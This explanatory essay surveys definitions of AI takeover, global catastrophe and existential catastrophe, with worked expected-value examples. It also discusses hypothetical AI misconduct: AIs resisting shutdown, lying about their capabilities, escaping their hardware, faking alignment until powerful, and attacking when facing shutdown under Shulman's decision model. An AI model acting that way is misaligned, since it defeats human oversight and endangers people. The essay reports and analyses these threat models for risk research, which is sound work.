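# What counts as an AI takeover catastrophe: global catastrophic, existential and suffering risk

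## What risk, catastrophe and takeover mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power over civilisation, against the wishes of the people who held it. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, regard it as one of the worst outcomes the technology could have, and many routinely call it a catastrophe. Writers on the subject disagree about what makes an event a catastrophe, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

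### Risks and catastrophes

A catastrophe is a bad event, and a risk is the chance that it happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) defines an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's long-term future.

In practice, people use "risk" for both the chance of a catastrophe and the catastrophe itself, even in published research. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives an example. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, modelling pandemics that start in laboratories, assumed that each pandemic had a one in ten thousand "chance of causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues later pointed out that this could mean either that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction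 or that one in ten thousand would carry some danger of extinction. The second can hardly be what the modellers meant, since any global pandemic carries at least a little danger of extinction. The forum writer MichaelA (2020) noted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* that people also sometimes use "s-risk", short for suffering risk, for the event itself, and proposed calling the event a "suffering catastrophe" so that "risk" could go back to meaning the chance.

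Distinguishing risk from catastrophe also separates disagreements about how likely an event is from disagreements about how bad it would be. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the figure should be 50 per cent disagrees with him about the risk, but may agree entirely about how bad the event would be. Someone else could think a takeover likely but deny that it would be a catastrophe.

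### Who holds power

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives one of the more careful definitions of takeover, in which misaligned AIs end up seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation by means other than trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deals. The condition about trade excludes cases where AIs might come to own a great deal through honest exchange, since they would not have seized it. A rogue system that holds only one data centre, or even one country, has not taken over either, because it does not hold effectively all the power. The definition also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as minds copied from human brains into software, hold an appreciable share of the power.

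Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls nearly the same event "loss of control". In his usage, an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about what it can do, or escaping from the computers it is supposed to run on. Loss of control is the extreme case, where this happens so widely, and people and better-behaved AIs correct it so poorly, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, "with humans sidelined, or dead".

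He likes the word "takeover" less, because it suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and end up with all the power between them, even while fighting and trading among themselves. Humans likewise became the dominant species without any group of humans having planned it. His concern about the word's connotations is fair, but the definition requires neither a plan nor a single AI, so it covers this kind of takeover too.

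It is harder to distinguish seizing power from receiving it. Carlsmith does not count it as a takeover when people give AIs power voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion. But voluntary transfers can make a later takeover easier, and he describes a spectrum of takeovers that differ in how much power people had already granted. At one end, an AI with almost no granted power breaks out of a high-security laboratory and still takes over. At the other, people already let AIs run companies, courts, police and armies before the AIs turn on them.

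In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that people may lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any abrupt seizure of power, as AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking. Strictly speaking, this is disempowerment (people's loss of power) without a takeover, even if people end up just as powerless as they would after one.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define "loss of control" even more broadly. They observe that most writers use the term to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Loss of control in this sense is broader than takeover, because people can lose control when AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if no AI gains control of anything.

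The definition also depends on the word "misaligned". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) shows that the word has at least three uses in machine learning research. Some researchers call a system misaligned whenever it does its task less than perfectly, such as when a chatbot invents a reference. Others use the word for harmful social effects, such as when a video recommendation system does exactly what its designers wanted but polarises its audience. Researchers concerned with takeover use it for an AI that steers the world towards outcomes people would not want.

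An argument that switches between these senses of "misaligned" will go wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that it would be unsurprising if AI agents were misaligned to some degree, but that the claim that misaligned agents would disempower humanity needs a much stronger sense of the word. Redwood Research uses a stronger sense, in which the AIs egregiously go against their developer's intentions and no other group of people controls them. In this report, "misaligned AI" means an AI whose aims go seriously against its developers' intentions.

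*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why such an AI might seek power. If an AI acts towards goals that conflict with human interests, people are an obstacle because they may correct it or switch it off, and it may prefer a world in which it is fully in control. Developers have relied on human evaluators to notice and penalise bad behaviour in training. That works less well once an AI can do things its evaluators do not understand, and a capable AI might fake good behaviour until it has enough power to stop pretending.

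Takeover, as defined here, concerns who holds power and how they got it. It leaves open how many people die, whether the resulting world is good, and whether anyone in it suffers. Carlsmith separates these questions in his six-premise argument. The fifth premise is that AI power-seeking will grow to the full disempowerment of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the first five and reject the sixth. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise reports that researchers tend to think a takeover would be an ethical catastrophe, and says this is especially plausible if humanity loses control over its future, people lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or everyone dies. Each of these outcomes is a further claim about what the AIs would do after taking over.

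### Lock-in and expected value

Some writers include permanence in the meaning of "takeover". AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an introductory series on AI safety, says that an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes inherently keeps that control for good. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, survivors may rebuild, whereas an AI in power would keep reshaping the world for its own ends. Permanent control is a reasonable prediction for an AI with long-term aims and no rivals left, but making that prediction part of the definition would rule out a takeover that collapses after thirty years. It is clearer to say that a takeover may or may not lead to lock-in.

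Lock-in is a state of the world that has become practically impossible to reverse. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that most people who talk about lock-in want to include a society that its ruling group could change at any time but never will, even though the term literally suggests a state nobody could leave. The definition that Forethought considers the best available, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is therefore based on uncertainty. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far less afterwards. The definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable".

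History gives some reason to doubt that anything stays locked in, because rulers die and their successors want different things. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove those limits. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it command of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. It could periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted from their purpose.

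People might not know that a lock-in had happened. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. A resistance forms, and most people rationally hope to see the regime fall in their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that the technology made the regime permanent from the start.

Knowing that a takeover was permanent would not settle its long-term value. Forethought notes that AIs that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. To call the takeover bad in the long term, one has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than the one people would have built. Nobody can observe either civilisation in advance, so this judgement has to be probabilistic.

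The usual tool for that is expected value: the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Take a deliberately crude example with three possible futures. In one, civilisation flourishes for a very long time, and someone gives it a value of 100. In another the world is empty, with a value of 0. The remaining future contains so much misery that it would be worse than an empty world, and its value is −100. If their probabilities are 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the expected value of the future is

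0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = 75.

Now some event changes the odds to 10, 70 and 20 per cent. The expected value drops to 10 + 0 − 20 = −10. The flourishing future still has a one in ten chance, but as far as anyone can judge at the time, the event has done enormous damage. Expected value lets us express that damage before we know the outcome.

The probabilities in such a sum are claims about what will happen, while the values are moral judgements that do not come from the arithmetic. Someone who thinks great misery matters far more might give the third future a value of −1,000, which lowers the expected value from 75 to 30 even if they accept the original probabilities.

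### Four things to count, and six cases

Definitions of catastrophe differ mainly in what they count as harm. Some are based on deaths and damage, so a global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms human well-being worldwide, such as an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people. Others are based on how much of the long-term future's value or potential an event destroys. A definition may also be based on the loss of human control, meaning people's power over their own lives or over the direction of civilisation, or on suffering anywhere, including in non-human minds.

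In many imagined takeovers all four go wrong together, so it is hard to tell which one a person objects to. Six invented cases separate the four.

- Case A: AIs take over and everyone dies.
- Case B: AIs attempt a takeover and fail. Fifty million people die, and people regain control.
- Case C: AIs take over without bloodshed. People live in comfort but have no influence, for ever.
- Case D: AIs take over and create vast numbers of suffering minds.
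- Case E: AIs take over and humanity dies out. The AIs build a civilisation of flourishing minds.
- Case F: A small group of people uses AI to seize permanent power.

The cases stipulate some facts that nobody living through them could be sure of. In case C, the comfort lasts. In case E, the AIs' civilisation consists of minds whose lives go well, not machines that only behave as if their lives do. The cases leave other facts open. Case A does not specify what the AIs do with the world once people are gone, and case E describes one possibility. In case D, people may or may not survive.

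Two of the six cases, B and F, are not AI takeovers. In case B the AIs never secure effectively all power, though Redwood Research points out that failed attempts could still kill many people. In case F humans end up with the power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) treats this as a separate danger and compares how bad the two would be. Whether a takeover is human or AI depends on whose intentions the AI is carrying out. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army and has it conquer a neighbouring country. The AI has not gone rogue, because the dictator intended the conquest, but it would if the dictator asked for the army back and it refused.

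## Catastrophe as deaths and damage on a global scale

A common way to define a catastrophe is by the harm it does to the people alive when it happens. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers from asteroids to artificial intelligence, use the title phrase loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They concede that the term has no sharp definition, but they do give examples. An event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region of the world escapes it entirely. They leave the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for an exact cut-off.

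"Global" has a broad meaning here. Their examples of past global catastrophes include the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Black Death in Europe, in which most of the deaths occurred within one country or continent. The size of the toll seems to matter more than its spread, so an AI attack that devastated a single large country could qualify.

### Rival thresholds

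Other researchers set the threshold much higher, usually as a share of the world's population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) counts events that kill about a tenth of humanity or, as quoted by ScienceAlert, "have a comparable impact". *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst-case climate change, requires the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply. It calls the loss of a tenth, with the same disruption, "global decimation". *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) collects several more definitions, including one set at a billion deaths and another with no number, which requires a large and damaging change in the global human system. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for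 the United Nations' disaster reduction office and the International Science Council, gives a range of 10 to 25 per cent and notes that researchers have not settled on a definition.

A little over 8 billion people are alive, so a tenth of humanity is more than 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million deaths. Two pandemics show how much this gap matters. According to HuffPost, the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty, and the Black Death may have killed closer to one in six. The table compares only the deaths in these pandemics and in case B, the failed takeover in which 50 million people die.

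| Threshold | 1918 influenza (up to 5% of humanity) | Black Death (about 17%) | Case B (about 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | passes | passes | passes |
| 10% of humanity (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | fails | passes | fails |
| 25% of humanity (Kemp and colleagues) | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 billion deaths (listed by Baum) | fails | fails | fails |

The Black Death fails the last test, a billion deaths, because fewer than a billion people were alive at the time. Today a billion deaths would be about an eighth of humanity.

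A threshold also needs a time period. Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades", whereas forecasters in the tournament that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on were asked about a tenth of humanity dying within five years. A famine that followed an AI attack and killed a tenth of humanity over twenty years would count under the first definition but might not under the second.

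None of these numbers is a natural boundary. Kemp and colleagues chose 10 per cent to represent a loss with some precedent and 25 per cent to represent an unprecedented one, and they call the choice partly arbitrary.

Wherever the line falls, a risk can qualify even when the likeliest outcome lies well below it. Baum points out that something is a global catastrophic risk if there is a nonzero chance that its severity exceeds the threshold, though one may disregard a vanishingly small chance. Take the 10 million mark and two invented kinds of AI incident. The first would kill 2 million people, almost for certain. The second would kill 1 million people 99 times in 100 and 100 million the remaining time, so its expected toll in millions is

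0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

Greater uncertainty about how bad an event would be tends to make it more likely to qualify as a global catastrophic risk, even when the expected toll is nearly the same. Failed takeover attempts are a good example, because there is no record from which to estimate how many people one would kill.

### Enough power to do great damage

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk concentrated on an AI that takes full control of the world. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the standard term for the power this would require, "decisive strategic advantage", which means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

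In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter on the many ways AI could cause a disaster, Sotala considers this definition too narrow. An AI might launch an attack that destroys much of humanity and the AI itself. The definition would exclude this event because the AI would not have achieved world domination, yet it would be strange to deny that the event was a catastrophe. Sotala therefore defines a *major* strategic advantage as a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause 10 million or more deaths.

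Sotala takes the figure of 10 million deaths from Bostrom and Cirkovic but uses it more strictly. They treated the threshold for a global catastrophe as a vague range and gave 10 million deaths as an example clearly above it, with $10 trillion of damage as an alternative. Sotala's wording requires the deaths.

An AI could reach this level without being superintelligent (surpassing people in every domain). It would need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people, in which its means of attack exceeded the world's defences. Sotala's chapter (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) notes that humans reached this level of capability long ago. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce some 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. Using such weapons to do damage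 on this scale would not have taken superhuman ability, so Sotala attributes the fact that nobody has yet done it to the values of the people in charge.

### Why an AI might attack too early

If an AI could eventually take over the world, it would seem to have every reason to wait until it was sure of winning. Sotala uses a simple model by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, to show when it might not. Let P be the AI's own estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, and let U be the value it places on an outcome. A rational AI attacks if

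P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 20. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 per cent. Now suppose it learns that its developers are about to shut it down, which lowers the value of cooperation to 2. The threshold falls to 2 per cent, so the AI will attack even if it thinks it has a 97 per cent chance of failing.

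An AI that relies on the human economy for electricity and hardware would endanger itself by wrecking that economy, and the risk of retaliation could also deter it from attacking. That risk is lower if it can hide, has human allies, or controls an organisation that nobody can attack without causing enormous collateral damage. It might also have aims well short of domination, such as extorting resources. This assumes that the AI acts rationally. Sotala adds that an irrational AI might attack without good reason, or hold back despite having one.

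*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala's summary of the chapter, describes two AI systems that could each achieve a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each may act while its odds are still slim. A scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs" extends this to many developers, whose systems are not yet very capable. Many of these AIs reason that a stronger rival may exist somewhere and that their own chances will only get worse, so they turn on humanity despite poor odds. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them, but none takes over the world.

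Some earlier estimates put little probability on disasters of this middling size. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll at an Oxford conference on the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answer was 10 per cent for at least a million deaths, 5 per cent for at least a billion, and 5 per cent for human extinction. For weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, the medians fell from 25 to 10 to 5 per cent. Medians from separate questions can't show what any one person believed, but the pattern suggests that many participants expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. A post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) also treated AI as a possible exception, rating outright extinction much less likely than lesser catastrophes for every other known risk.

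Sotala's scenarios are a reasonable answer to this all-or-nothing picture, but they require either several AIs of comparable ability or one that perceives a threat to itself, and these conditions may not hold. A single system far ahead of its rivals and secure in its position would have much less reason to take risks.

### From a lesser catastrophe to an existential one

Even someone who cares only about existential catastrophe has reason to worry about these failed attempts. Sotala argues that widespread destruction could produce "global turbulence", a condition in which existing institutions are challenged and people find it harder to coordinate and plan for the long term. Another AI project might then get out of control and do even more damage. In case B, for example, the government might be too busy restoring the water supply to inspect the next dangerous AI system.

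The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles what Kemp and colleagues call a latent risk, where a shock that society could absorb in good times becomes dire after an earlier disaster. No one knows how often it would operate. GiveWell's author saw some chance that a global catastrophe would have lasting effects on civilisation, but called the probability highly uncertain. A catastrophe could also reduce later risk. Kemp and colleagues note that the idea of nuclear winter spurred disarmament efforts in the 1980s, and a failed AI attack would presumably frighten people more than a scientific hypothesis did. Survivors might regulate AI far more strictly than they otherwise would.

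Sotala's second reason for studying lesser advantages is that some defences might stop every AI from dominating the world and still leave an AI able to kill millions. Planning for the more powerful AI is usually the cautious choice, because people who can handle it can probably handle a weaker one. But if researchers discuss only world domination, and it turns out to be extremely improbable, their whole analysis may look irrelevant even though much of the danger remains.

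### Judging case B

Case B is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's criteria, with five times the deaths they require. Its death toll is far below the thresholds of a tenth or a quarter of humanity, so it would meet those only if the wider disruption were judged to have a comparable impact. The AIs had what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, but not a decisive one.

Some usage would also exclude case B because people regain control. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* interprets the literature on global catastrophic risk as requiring permanent, irreversible outcomes. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Bostrom and Cirkovic's list, which includes both world wars and the 1918 influenza, since humanity recovered from all of them. The lower threshold gives the more sensible result here. Fifty million deaths is roughly the toll of that influenza, and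 a vocabulary for AI disasters should have a strong word for such an event.

Case B also shows the appeal of counting deaths and damage. Within a few years, statisticians could estimate how many people had died, and people with very different moral views could agree that the event was a catastrophe without comparing the futures that two civilisations might have had. Kemp and colleagues make this argument for climate research. They object that the usual definition of existential risk, as a lasting loss of human potential, is deeply ambiguous until society specifies its long-term values, and they argue that scientists can study the pathways to mass death without waiting for that. Measuring harm in lives or money also lets people compare AI with other dangers, which Bostrom and Cirkovic consider necessary because attention is scarce and prevention is costly.

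The count would still involve judgement. Large disasters cause much of their damage indirectly, through the breakdown of social order, and someone would have to decide whether to count a death from hunger two years after an attack on the power grid.

### Takeovers in which nobody dies

The main weakness of this approach appears in case C, the permanent but bloodless takeover. Nobody dies, and there may be no economic damage; output might even rise. An event that permanently ended human self-government could therefore fall below both thresholds, while an influenza season that killed 10 million people would meet one.

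Bostrom and Cirkovic's wording covers more than their figures for deaths and damage. They name worldwide tyrannies among the possible global catastrophes. They also grade risks by intensity, and their "terminal" grade includes a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life as well as death. A bloodless takeover that left most people miserable would therefore qualify. In case C, however, people are comfortable, so calling it a catastrophe on this definition would require arguing that powerlessness in itself drastically lowers human well-being. That claim is disputed, and relying on it gives up the main advantage of counting deaths, which is that people can agree on the result without first agreeing on what makes a life go well.

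One of Sotala's scenarios raises the same difficulty. In "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another until AIs make all the decisions. The AIs keep giving people things they like, at least for a while, and nobody dies in the scenario as described. Sotala lists it under major strategic advantage, which is defensible, because AIs that ran everything could presumably kill 10 million people. But then the scenario counts because of what the AIs might do later, not because people have already lost power.

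### A stricter use of "catastrophic"

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, use nearly the same vocabulary for much worse events. They define a catastrophic outcome of AI as a global catastrophe that results in human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they set aside both the wider class of existential risks and suffering risks. By this definition, case B is not catastrophic, despite its 50 million deaths. Case C presumably isn't either, since people survive in comfort.

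Their definition does not require a takeover. They sort catastrophes partly by AI's stage of development: narrow AI, which excels at one kind of task; "young" AI, which can improve itself but does not yet hold power; and mature AI, which holds power. At the earliest stage, a computer virus with some narrow AI abilities might turn billions of autonomous robots against people and cause human extinction, without any AI having sought to rule. At the middle stage, an AI still confined by its creators might cause a catastrophe in order to escape.

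Turchin and Denkenberger do not always follow their own definition. They write that a virus in nuclear weapon control systems could be a global catastrophic risk even if it infected only a few of them. A few nuclear explosions could kill millions of people without destroying civilisation, so the example fits Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition better than their own.

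## Catastrophe as extinction or the loss of humanity's long-term future

Anyone who counts only deaths will see human extinction as only slightly worse than a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was badly wrong. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years.

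Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes Parfit and estimates how many future lives would be lost. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, each for about a century, there will be some 10¹⁶ further lives, or more than a million for every person alive today, even without any settlement of space. On this view, most of the harm in an existential catastrophe is the loss of the future that would otherwise have followed.

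### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by classifying risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are "terminal" (fatal or permanently crippling) for humanity as a whole, as a life sentence in prison is for one person. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

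He divided existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never develop much further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (the things we value slowly disappear). AI takeover appears as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, someone gives a superintelligence a mathematical problem and it converts the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given.

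The bang fits its category awkwardly because the machine survives. The machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading Earth-originating intelligent life may not have gone extinct. The same problem affects case A, in which AIs take over and everyone dies. Whether case A counts as an existential catastrophe under this wording may depend on what the AIs do with the world afterwards.

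The 2012 paper reworded the definition so that an existential risk had to threaten either "premature extinction" or a drastic and lasting loss of the potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom included "premature" because everything ends eventually. He counts it as an existential success if humanity lasts until the universe runs down and has by then achieved a good part of what it could. The word "desirable" makes explicit that someone has to judge which developments are worth having.

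The paper also replaced the bangs and whimpers with four classes based on "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive and never reach it. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that only a small part of the possible value is ever realised. Or the outcome might be good at first and ruined later. An AI takeover that does not end in extinction would usually count as a flawed outcome. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation in which machines have replaced people but have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

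### Potential and expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests definitions of existential catastrophe on two imagined dictatorships. The first rules the Earth for thousands of years, with surveillance so thorough that rebellion is impossible, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A definition based on extinction would place the catastrophe at the eruption, although humanity had lost nearly everything when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition, which also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential, correctly places it at the takeover. The second dictatorship shows that this definition is hard to apply when nobody can be sure whether a loss is permanent.

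The second dictatorship leaves people a slight chance of escape. If it is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event people want to avoid. But if it is one and people then escape, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever we care about.

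This also allows for an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that leaves expected value much higher than before. The origin of life on Earth may have been one. If people escaped from the second dictatorship, they would have gone through an existential catastrophe and then a eucatastrophe.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the idea of potential and gave the shortest definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Such a catastrophe can leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives with little or no value. The term "humanity" is again broad. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Ord did not mean to exclude other animals or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

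The destruction need not be complete. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord includes cases with a remote chance of recovery and leaves the threshold vague, but says that "very little remains". He also includes events that nobody would notice as disasters, such as locking in the present state of the world if humanity could achieve far more. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

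Ord deliberately did not specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In most of her survey of definitions, Greaves tries to work out what such phrases could mean.

### Why extinction alone is too narrow

Hardly anyone in the field limits existential risk to extinction. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) found only one author who used the term that way. Extinction is still the natural place to begin, because it is easy to understand and everyone includes it.

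The simplest definition says that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. Greaves refines this in stages, first by requiring the extinction to be premature, since the species cannot outlast the universe. The definition also shouldn't depend on whether the species itself survives. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls this the problem of good extinction: if our descendants evolved into a species that was better than us by uncontroversial standards, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but the change looks desirable. It also doesn't matter where the survivors live, provided that their lives on other planets go as well as they would have here.

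The repaired version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, *sentient* life. The word "sentient" helps with case A. If the AIs that killed everyone are not sentient, the event still counts as an extinction even though they survive. If they are sentient, it might not count. Whether such successors could have valuable lives is a separate question.

Even this version leaves out events that seem about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people's lives are poor, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Each would enormously reduce the total well-being of future people.

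Some people also doubt that extinction would be very bad. They may think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us. They could still dread a permanent global tyranny and find it useful to have a word that covers it.

For those who think extinction would be enormously bad, Greaves proposes using it as a benchmark. An existential catastrophe would then be any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies.

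### Value lost after the fact

The most direct way to apply the benchmark is to look at what actually happens. An event would be an existential catastrophe if it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody living at the time could be sure whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Suppose a group uses AI to set up a world dictatorship that looks permanent. If it collapses after forty years, it was never an existential catastrophe on this definition, even if it was reasonable to call it one in the first year. The definition is still usable for planning, because people can estimate the chance that such a regime would last and work to reduce that chance.

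More strangely, a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines someone helping a pedestrian across the road. The delay changes which people are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. She finds it a little odd to call the help an existential catastrophe, but not obviously harmful. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians, because as far as anyone could tell beforehand, walking past was just as likely to lead to such a takeover.

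Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would exclude the road crossing, because the tyranny is a distant effect of it. The deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami would still count. But this rule would also exclude the clearest existential catastrophes, since most of the harm in extinction or permanent dictatorship is spread over all the time that follows. The definition could instead require that the loss be reasonably predictable, but Greaves suggests that it would then be simpler to define the catastrophe by what people could expect.

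### The formula

Her definition in terms of expected value compares two losses. Event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V,p] − E[V,p_C] > α(E[V,p] − E[V,p_X]).

V is the value of a possible future, and p gives the probability of each future, so E[V,p] is the expected value of the future as things stand. The probabilities become p_C if we suppose that C happens, so the left side is the expected value that C would destroy.

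X is humanity's immediate but painless extinction. The bracket on the right is the value that would be lost if X happened, which Greaves uses to measure the value of humanity's future. The number α is the fraction of that value that must be lost. She says that 50 and 90 per cent would both be reasonable choices.

In the simplest cases, extinction has a value of 0 and the formula measures only the share of expected value lost. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100. If case B, the failed takeover with 50 million deaths, lowered that only to 98 because civilisation would almost certainly recover, the 2% loss would be far below the threshold.

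Measuring the loss against extinction matters when part of the universe's value doesn't depend on us. Suppose distant aliens have lives worth 1,000 in total, humanity's future is expected to add 100, and a takeover would reduce that 100 to 10. The takeover would lower total expected value from 1,100 to 1,010, a loss of only about 8 per cent. But extinction would lower it to 1,000, so the takeover would destroy 90 per cent of the value that extinction would. With a threshold of one half, the formula therefore counts the takeover as a catastrophe.

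The benchmark works only for people who think extinction would be bad. If someone expects so much misery that the future has an expected value of −10, compared with 0 for extinction, the right side of the formula is negative, and equals −5 when α is one half. An event that changes nothing destroys 0 value, which is greater than −5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that people with such views would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be.

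The formula's result also depends on which kind of probability is used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers *evidential* ones, which measure how strongly the evidence available to a particular evaluator at a particular time supports each outcome. The two can differ. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding on it could not rule the danger out.

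### Finding out about a catastrophe

"Supposing that C happens" can mean two things, and Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case shows why the difference matters. In this case, a dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. The question is what to say about the day everyone else finds out.

Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. They value the future at 100 if the regime falls, 5 if it does not, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. Then somebody publishes compelling evidence that the regime is permanent. If people update on it in the ordinary way, by conditioning, they become nearly certain of this and the expected value drops to about 5. By the formula, the publication has destroyed about 94 per cent of the value of the future, but it only revealed a catastrophe that happened when the regime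 took power.

Greaves avoids this with *counterfactual imaging*, an operation that holds fixed everything the publication would not affect. Publishing evidence cannot make a vulnerable regime permanent, so the probability of lock-in stays at 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent now covers scenarios in which the regime is vulnerable and the published evidence happens to be misleading. The expected value stays at 90.5, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

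Decision theorists use the same distinction for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an act that is evidence of a good outcome without causing it. In the case of AI, a research result showing that a takeover is likely would be terrible news, but publishing it would not be an existential catastrophe and might even help prevent one.

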